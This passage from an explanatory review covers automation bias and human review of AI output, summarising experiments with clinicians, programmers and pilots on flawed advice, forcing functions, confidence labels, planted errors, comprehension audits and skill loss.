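The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, but the experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the novices to get the answer right when the system was wrong. A hospital that judged its radiologists by their results on the cases where the suggestions were right would have seen no reason to prefer the experienced ones.

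*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

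Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed-advice group also ranked the correct diagnosis first less often (76.1% against 90.5%). Three of the six recommendations this group received were still sound, so if only the other three cases were affected, the harm in those cases was about twice as large. GPT-4o is an old model, but its age matters little to the result because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

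The trial shows that a 20-hour course did not make physicians immune to bad advice. It can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. It also doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without AI, because it compared good advice with bad, as the radiologist study did, and part of the difference is the help that good advice gave.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, compared wrong AI advice with no advice. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients in written cases of acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each treated with a different drug. Clinicians made the right decision about a drug 62% of the time when working alone, but only 50% of the time when an AI system showed them a wrong prediction, no better than a coin toss for each drug.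 The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the fall, but probably not all 12 points over nine cases.

Experience seems to protect people, but studies disagree on how much. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested doctors and medical students on ear infections. Wrong advice misled students most, and on the study's index it did not mislead doctors with 11 or more years of experience. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, however, still lost 37 points. These researchers could not assign experience at random, so older doctors may also differ from younger ones in other ways, such as their attitude to computers.

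Some of this harm may have little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the medical advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate whichever label it carried, so they might have followed a mistaken colleague just as readily. In practice, though, a colleague advises a few doctors, while a widely used AI system can give the same wrong advice in thousands of hospitals.

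### Average benefit and failures to use good advice

AI advice may still help doctors overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises pooled evidence from Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely between studies, and there was a substantial risk of publication bias.

The X-ray study illustrates how feedback can improve average accuracy and still cause errors. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8, so feedback improves average accuracy as long as it is right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the break-even point is about 42%, which almost any usable system would exceed. A hospital could therefore be right to introduce the system and still find that its staff approve many of the system's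 mistakes, the same trade-off Skitka found among students with an aid.

People also ignore advice that is right. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone. The magazine attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that the machine is more accurate, and describes it as strongest among highly trained experts. If so, some of the experts' resistance to wrong advice could come from a general reluctance to follow advice. However, the more experienced doctors in the ear infection study were less likely than students to cling to their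 own mistakes when the advice was right, so they seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad.

It is unclear how common overreliance is in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that 10 of 57 studies described overreliance or a related bias, while others described doctors who dismissed alerts or lost trust in a system after seeing it make an error. This count reflects what researchers chose to write about, so it does not measure the share of doctors or decisions affected.

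### From the laboratory to ordinary work

These experiments show that some features of a system, such as constant reliability or a wrong recommendation, cause people to miss errors. But they are a poor guide to how many errors people miss at work, because they can overestimate or underestimate the number.

Errors are far more common in experiments than in the output of a good AI agent. Each of Dissanayake's participants received six programs, four of them defective. The physicians in the flawed-advice group in Pakistan got wrong recommendations in three of six cases, and Parasuraman's automatic system missed at least one malfunction in eight. Researchers use such high error rates because studying rare errors takes so long. If only 1 program in 200 had a silent defect, collecting 71 of them would take 14,200 tasks. Each of the 36 programmers would have to do about 390, which at eight minutes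 a task is more than 50 hours of work. People become less willing to report errors as errors become rarer, so reviewers in ordinary work probably catch a smaller share than volunteers who see a new defect every few minutes.

Low stakes have the opposite effect. One of Dissanayake's participants said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the work were serious. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people answered questions with AI advice that was usually wrong. When nothing depended on their answers, people with the advice were correct about a third as often as people without it, and more confident. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. A doctor treating a real patient has more to lose than a doctor assessing a written case, and may check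 more carefully than these trials suggest.

Experiments are also short. Parasuraman's participants took about 20 minutes to become complacent and worked for two hours in all. Over several months, a reviewer might check less and less, or learn which kinds of task the system gets wrong and concentrate on those. Two hours is also too little time to lose a skill. In another experiment from the 1992 report, people let a computer take over one of their tasks for ten minutes at a time, and they did not perform significantly worse when they took the task back. A pilot or programmer who has left a task to a machine for a year may not recover so easily.

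## Experiments on designs that make reviewers think

If competing tasks and a system's steady reliability make people miss errors, a designer might help them catch more by interrupting the routine with a delay, a question, a warning that the system is unsure, or a planted error. Such a feature could also waste time, make people reject good output, or annoy them so much that they switch it off, so a higher catch rate alone doesn't show that a design is worth using.

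### Making people decide for themselves

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions on people taking advice from an AI. Doctors already used such techniques, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In an online experiment, the researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

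Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation that listed the ingredients it had recognised and compared possible replacements. One version also told them when the AI was unsure. The three forcing functions showed the same suggestion and explanation, but only after people clicked a button to see them, gave their own answer, or waited 30 seconds.

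The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The last row follows from the other two, since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people were right more than three times as often with a forcing function as without one. They followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time with a forcing function and 64% without one, and made other mistakes about equally often in both cases. But people who never saw the AI's suggestion were right much more often still, so the forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost by showing people a wrong suggestion.

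The forcing functions did not improve accuracy over all meals. They seem to have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, although the five-point difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy when the AI errs in fewer than about one case in five. Forcing could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. If the AI erred in one case in 100, accepting a wrong answer would have to be about 26 times as harmful for forcing to be worthwhile.

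Delays also add up. In the earlier example of 1,000 agent actions, waiting 30 seconds before each would take more than eight hours. If people then followed bad suggestions 16 percentage points less often, as they did with the meals, they would stop one or two more of the 10 dangerous actions. Waiting only before the 100 commands that delete or send data would take 50 minutes and stop nearly as many, because those commands include nine of the 10 dangerous actions. Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest saving the strongest forcing functions for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

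The researchers had predicted that people would dislike the interfaces that made them perform better, and they wrote in their summary that the most effective designs got the worst ratings. The average ratings support this only weakly. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, participants gave the forcing functions an average of 3.62 and the simpler AI designs 3.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. Trust did not differ significantly either, and participants found the task equally difficult. They did rate the forcing functions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64).

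The evidence for a trade-off is mostly correlational. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. But this would happen even if the design had no effect on how much people liked the system, because people who trust an AI tend to follow it whether or not it is right. The three forcing functions also did not differ significantly in performance or ratings, so the experiment cannot show that the most effective one was the least popular.

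Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of correct ingredients from 8% to 29% among people in the upper half on this measure, and from 9% to 26% in the lower half. On the whole task, which included finding the best replacement, only the upper half improved significantly. The upper half also liked the forcing functions less than the simpler designs, while the lower half liked both about equally. A designer could therefore add some friction for people who don't enjoy thinking hard without necessarily driving them away.

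### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI agents show users a plan before starting work, so a reviewer can stop a mistake early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions for such plans. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

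One group of participants had to choose a step in the plan and work out what the AI had assumed. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". The researchers then checked whether each person's written feedback identified the planted error.

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the study doesn't establish that either question is better than none. The control group also had some friction, because everyone answered a question about the plan and rated the draft before the forcing function.

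A second analysis, which adjusted for the tasks and for people's traits, appears to contradict the first. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the group that did both exercises, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group, which reverses the order in the raw results. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw results show them doing worse. The researchers may have accidentally coded wrong answers as right in this analysis. If so, the adjusted figures would be 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for the control group. Confirming this would require rechecking the data, and even then the evidence would be mixed, because the gap was significant in one of the researchers' tests but not in a stricter one.

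Participants found the assumptions question the least mentally demanding. In separate interviews, 12 people tried both questions and a version with no question. Six preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the what-if question, and one preferred no question. In the main experiment, people rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either alone, but Ghosh and colleagues found no corresponding fall in how often they accepted flawed work. A designer who chose both exercises because of these ratings would have given reviewers more work with no measurable benefit.

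### Showing how confident the system is

A label showing the system's confidence requires no extra step from users, so it might improve their judgement without making the product less comfortable. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. Its label was appropriate on eight of the 20 puzzles (high confidence when right or low confidence when wrong), misleading on seven, and "medium" on the other five.

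Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 20 points when the confidence label was appropriate (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), but by only 2 points when it was misleading (0 to 4). A high-confidence label on wrong advice made people more likely to abandon a correct answer. The study's index of this tendency was 0.46 when wrong advice had a high-confidence label and 0.14 when it had a low-confidence one. But when the label showed low confidence, people often rejected correct advice.

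Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were misleading. A simpler explanation also fits the results. Participants may have tended to follow confident advice and ignore hesitant advice, which works well when labels are accurate and badly when they are misleading. Each type of label also came with different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the puzzles were.

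Participants rated the advice as more useful when the AI expressed high rather than low confidence (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). They also rated it as more useful with appropriate labels than with misleading ones, but this difference was only about a fifth as large (2.21 against 2.09). Exaggerated confidence could therefore please users more than honest labels would.

Even honest confidence labels help only with errors that lower the system's confidence. If a coding agent writes a billing program that doesn't handle refunds, and its confidence in the code stays high, it will report high confidence, and a reviewer who relies on the label will skip the check.

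### Friction for doctors reading scans

Researchers have also tried friction in small studies with doctors. In *Never tell me the odds* (2024), Cabitza, Natali and colleagues withheld the AI's verdict completely. Sixteen orthopaedic doctors each looked for fractures in 18 spine X-rays and made a diagnosis. They then saw three similar past cases with known diagnoses, two that supported their own and one that contradicted it.

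Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. Six of the ten specialists became more accurate, but none of the six trainees did. Even so, the trainees rated the system as more useful than the specialists did. An advantage of the design is that doctors never see a verdict, so they can't blindly follow one. But the study did not compare it with ordinary AI advice, so it doesn't show which would lead to fewer errors.

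In *Let me think!* (2023), a similar team tried to make 16 orthopaedic doctors question the AI's verdict on an X-ray. After the verdict, the doctors saw two similar X-rays, one that the AI had classified correctly and one that it had got wrong. They changed about 4% of their diagnoses, more often for the worse, and some experienced doctors abandoned correct answers. The experienced doctors nevertheless found the examples more useful than the less experienced doctors did.

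This design may have failed because it made doctors doubt the AI without helping them judge when to doubt it. The examples showed that the AI could be wrong about X-rays like the one under review, but not whether it was wrong about that one. Reviewer B in the earlier example had a similar problem, knowing the agent's average error rate but not which actions to suspect.

Only one of these studies used radiologists. In preliminary work from 2025, Rubegni, Natali and colleagues asked 11 radiologists in Switzerland to compare two interfaces for reading MRI scans. One gave a single diagnosis to accept or reject, and the other gave three or four possible diagnoses with evidence for each. The radiologists tended to prefer the second and did not find it harder to use, although some expected it to take an extra minute. After the researchers corrected for the number of statistical comparisons, the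 only clear difference was that radiologists thought the second interface would fit more easily into their work. The researchers measured how acceptable the radiologists found the interfaces, but not how accurate their diagnoses were.

### Are the most effective designs the least liked?

These results do not show that people generally dislike the designs that work best. The clearest evidence that they do comes from the meal experiment, where people who enjoyed mental effort gained most from forcing and liked it less. But in the writing experiment, the most promising question was also the least demanding, and more interviewees preferred it than any alternative. Appropriate confidence labels improved both accuracy and ratings. The experienced orthopaedic doctors valued friction that made diagnoses slightly worse.

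It is safer to conclude that ratings do not show which design helps reviewers catch the most errors. People can prefer a design because it helps them, because it makes them feel careful, or because its output sounds confident, much as they can prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. A company therefore needs to measure catch rates separately from satisfaction.

The experiments may also make friction look more acceptable than it would be at work. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes on average and the writing experiment about an hour, and both paid their participants. Someone who answers the same question 50 times a day has more reason to resent it and more opportunity to learn an answer that gets rid of it. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* (2025), warn that badly designed or excessive friction can cause frustration and habituation, and that making people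 think alone first may be counterproductive when time is short. Their position paper has no new data, but approval fatigue makes it plausible that reviewers could get used to a question about assumptions and click through it.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

People in the meal experiment who saw an explanation immediately still followed most of the AI's wrong suggestions. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the overlooked one was missing from the list. But to notice this, participants had to search the photograph for the main source of carbohydrate, which was the task they had hoped the AI would do.

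An explanation is more useful when checking it takes less work than doing the task. For Dissanayake's billing program, which ignored refunds, an explanation could include the test with a charge and an equal refund, which is much quicker to check than every calculation in the code. A written assurance that the program handles refunds correctly would not make the check easier. Similarly, a link to the exact passage that supports a claim saves the reader a search, unlike a paragraph on why the claim is plausible.

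In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea on people solving mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check. In the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, such an explanation lowers c, the effort of checking. A forcing function leaves c unchanged and makes people put in some of that effort whether or not they think the check is worthwhile.

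Bad explanations can also make people reject good advice. In *Explanations considered harmful* (2024), Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 students an AI's answers to logic puzzles. When the answer was right but the explanation was irrelevant, the students were less accurate than when both were sound, but not significantly less confident. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study was small and the two kinds of explanation came with different puzzles.

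An agent that made a mistake is a poor choice to explain its own work. If it left refunds out of the program, it probably won't test them either. A reviewer can reduce this problem by deciding what to test before reading the agent's account, or by getting tests from someone who hasn't seen its code.

### Planted errors and practice at the task

Making a check easy doesn't help if the reviewer has stopped looking. Airports try to keep baggage screeners alert with threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. This gives screeners regular practice and feedback. It also lets managers estimate how many threats each screener catches, which they couldn't do from real weapons alone because those are too rare.

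Signal detection theory suggests that seeded errors could help a reviewer of AI catch more dangerous actions. In the earlier model, when 1% of actions are dangerous, a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible catches only about 10% of them. Suppose an organisation adds 100 harmless fakes of dangerous actions to 1,000 real actions, 10 of which are dangerous. Real and fake dangers now make up 10% of what the reviewer sees. If the reviewer adjusts the threshold to this rate and can't recognise the fakes, the catch rate rises to about 46%, so the reviewer stops four or five of the real dangers instead of one.

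Reviewers would have to check 100 extra items and would wrongly reject about 17 more safe actions. These figures come from a model, but the bursts of frequent targets that Caruso and colleagues describe had a similar effect. Those experiments used images, however, and it is easier to make a convincing fake weapon than a convincing fake error in a long program. If the planted errors are too obvious or too alike, reviewers may learn to spot them and still miss real errors. The measured catch rate would then overstate how often reviewers catch real errors.

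With an agent, the software must also ensure that a planted command cannot run even if the reviewer approves it. An organisation also needs enough planted items to estimate the catch rate accurately. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from 100 items would typically be within about 10 percentage points of it, while an estimate from 10 could be off by 30.

Another way to restore attention is to hand the task back to the person temporarily. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a simulated flight similar to the one in the earlier complacency experiments. Halfway through the second of three 30-minute sessions, some participants took over the monitoring from the automatic system for ten minutes. Until then, all participants had caught few of the automation's failures. After the automatic system resumed, those who had taken over caught significantly more.

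The ten minutes may have helped by reminding people what a failure looked like, by giving them practice, or by breaking the routine. A periodic alert, like the one a partly automated car gives an inattentive driver, only breaks the routine. A programmer's equivalent of the ten minutes might be to write one part of each project without the agent. The programmer would lose the time the agent would have saved, and a 90-minute experiment can't show how often people would need to do the task themselves to stay alert for months.

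### Audits of what people understand

Seeded errors test whether a reviewer notices particular mistakes. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a broader test for AI companies, whose staff increasingly approve AI-produced code and experiments. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change in how the company trains a model, and question the people responsible for it. The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes.

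Staff could use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. Between them, they would have to explain the design, how the code works and why they made their choices. They would not have to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the field understands. The auditors would look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it, and would give too little notice for anyone to learn it afterwards.

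A team that failed would have to pause releases that depended on the work until it corrected the problem. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the team's authority to release anything and withdraw affected releases. Individual employees would not face discipline or worse performance reviews, which might make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

Auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a share f of a company's projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

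chance of finding a failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors also look for warning signs, such as large changes that received little human review. But one failure in a sample chosen this way would not show how common the problem is.

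Comprehension audits are still a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues report that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while human review comments per line have fallen, which is the problem the audits are meant to solve. They expect audits to encourage more careful work, citing a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The effect may depend on how people are held accountable, since simply telling Skitka's students that they had to check made no significant difference.

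Understanding a program also doesn't guarantee that people catch its errors. A team could explain a billing program's design well and still have overlooked the missing refunds. Failing an audit is more informative than passing one, because people who can't explain what a program does are unlikely to have reviewed it properly. To find out whether audits improve oversight, a company could plant errors in the work of teams that expect audits and teams that don't, then compare their catch rates. It should give the second group as much extra time for ordinary review as the first group spends on audits, since audits are worthwhile only if they help more than spending those hours reading the code.

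## Before-and-after studies of skill

Planted errors and audits measure a reviewer's ability at one moment. To learn whether working with AI has changed that ability, researchers need a baseline. They also have to measure unaided skill and the catch rate separately from joint performance (how well the person and the AI do together), because a tool can raise joint performance while the other two fall.

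A large Swedish trial of breast screening, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, is strong evidence only about joint performance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, and AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

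These results are a good reason to use the AI, but very different radiologists could have produced them. Suppose the radiologists accept every cancer the AI finds. Together they detect 80.5% of cancers if the AI finds 80% and the radiologists catch 1 in 40 of the rest, or if the AI finds 61% and the radiologists catch half of the rest. The trial's detection rates can't distinguish these cases, and they don't show how well the radiologists would now read scans alone.

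An experienced doctor may perform poorly without AI because they have lost a skill, while a trainee who has always worked with AI may never have acquired it. Testing the same person twice can reveal a loss, but it can miss a failure to learn, because a trainee's score may rise and still end up lower than it would have been without the AI.

### Fewer growths found in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the colon with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

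Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The system then switched on or off according to the date, so the doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

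The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic procedures, including those that used AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers couldn't fully check this, because they didn't know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

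On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, also below the 28.4% from before they began using it. This leaves the same doubt, because detection would fall on days with and without AI if patients were healthier, or if doctors had lost skill that the AI only partly made up for.

Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. Someone who compared only the two kinds of day in early 2022 would have concluded that the AI raised detection by about 3 points, although detection on both was lower than it had been in the autumn. They therefore suggest that randomized trials showing a benefit from AI may have compared it with doctors whom the AI had already made worse.

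If the AI did cause the fall, it seems likely that the doctors grew used to having the system search for them and looked less carefully when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI. The doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to recognise an adenoma, since they had 27.6 years of experience on average and the AI-assisted procedures in the analysis come to only about 39 per doctor. A habit of looking less carefully would be easier to correct than lost skill.

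The effect on patients is uncertain too. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after). But these growths are so rare that the confidence interval includes both a fall and a rise of about half.

### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more than 1,000.

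| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the "after" procedures | While doctors still used AI on other days | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or larger |
| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
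| Less experienced doctors, before and after | None took part | 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio for experienced doctors | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI (39.5%), but their unaided detection afterwards did not differ significantly from its level at the start. The experienced doctors showed no significant change in any phase.

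The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If the true effect on experienced doctors were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap this large between the odds ratios about 7% of the time. The Norwegian interval also includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

The results may also differ because the researchers counted different things. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier randomized trial in which AI raised detection of adenomas of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. If doctors came to rely on AI to find the smallest growths, their scores would fall on the Polish measure but hardly change on the Norwegian one.

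Pedersen and colleagues propose that the harm is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up and had time to recover. However, the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a study that also tested doctors who were still using AI and found no fall. Its 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. Doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided procedures, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide some harm. The same problem affects the seven less experienced doctors in their own trial, who did their final procedures about two years after joining. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

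A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI and so had little reason to get worse without it. They found polyps in 26.7% of procedures with the AI and 28.3% before they had it, so it apparently helped them little. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

The colonoscopy studies make a temporary loss of attention plausible, but they do not establish that AI caused it. A change in the Polish patients is another serious explanation. Researchers could rule this out by showing doctors the same recorded procedures before and after months of AI use, in random order and mixed with new ones. If they included recordings in which the AI had failed to mark a growth, they could also measure the catch rate.

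### Pilots' hands and pilots' heads

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have, and studies of pilots suggest that different parts of a skill fade at different speeds. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and working out the aircraft's position.

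Airline pilots, however, still supervise the automation while it flies, and supervising might itself keep their knowledge fresh. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took the automation away one part at a time. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, but only two reported ever practising with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, turned off. They nevertheless flew reasonably well without these aids. On the way to the airport, they strayed off course in 1 of 48 assignments and missed their altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 48.

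The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon instead of by computer. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could operate the beacon equipment, so their main difficulty was keeping track of where they were and what came next.

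The experimenters also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. This comes close to measuring a catch rate, because the pilots had to find faults that the automation did not report. They remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but diagnosed the problem in only 37. When the altimeter failed, 12 of the 16 pilots followed its wrong reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though another altimeter in the cockpit was working.

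Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the experiment doesn't show that their skills had declined. Navigating by beacon and handling instrument failures may be harder than steering. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), which fits Casner and colleagues' idea that people keep these skills by actively following what the automation does. But inattentive pilots might have made more errors even if they had never used automation.

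Later work suggests that hand-flying skill fades too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports on 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month and use automation intensively, followed the ideal path less accurately than short-haul pilots, though this comparison can't separate the effect of automation from that of flying less often. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. These findings are compatible with Casner's result, because Casner counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while the later study measured average deviation from the path, which can grow well before pilots become unsafe.

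Pilots may not notice the decline. Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. On every manoeuvre, they performed below the standard for a US airline transport certificate, yet they believed they were still highly skilled.

### People who learn with AI from the start

Pilots and senior doctors learned their work before they handed part of it over. Shen and Tamkin tested what happens when people have AI help while still learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). The study came out of a research programme at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The researchers gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz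 on Trio without AI.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent as long as 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant.

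The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
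| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people who used the AI to understand the library averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 who had it do the work or find the errors averaged about 33%. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned to debug. The people who asked only about concepts also ran into many errors and fixed them themselves.

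Participants chose how to use the AI, so these differences may partly reflect who they were. A programmer who is curious about how a library works will probably ask more questions and also learn more without any AI. The groups were also tiny, and to find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to assign some people to do it. Access to the assistant was randomly assigned, so the study does show that access reduced what people had learned by the end of the session. But the quiz came immediately afterwards, so the study can't show whether the gap lasts. Anthropic expects coding agents to have a stronger effect than a chat assistant. That is plausible, since someone using an agent doesn't even have to paste in the code, but the experiment didn't test it.

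Other studies also link the harm to letting the AI do the thinking. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. People asked for help more often when access was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. But people who struggle with a puzzle are also more likely to ask for help, so the AI may not have caused all of the difference.

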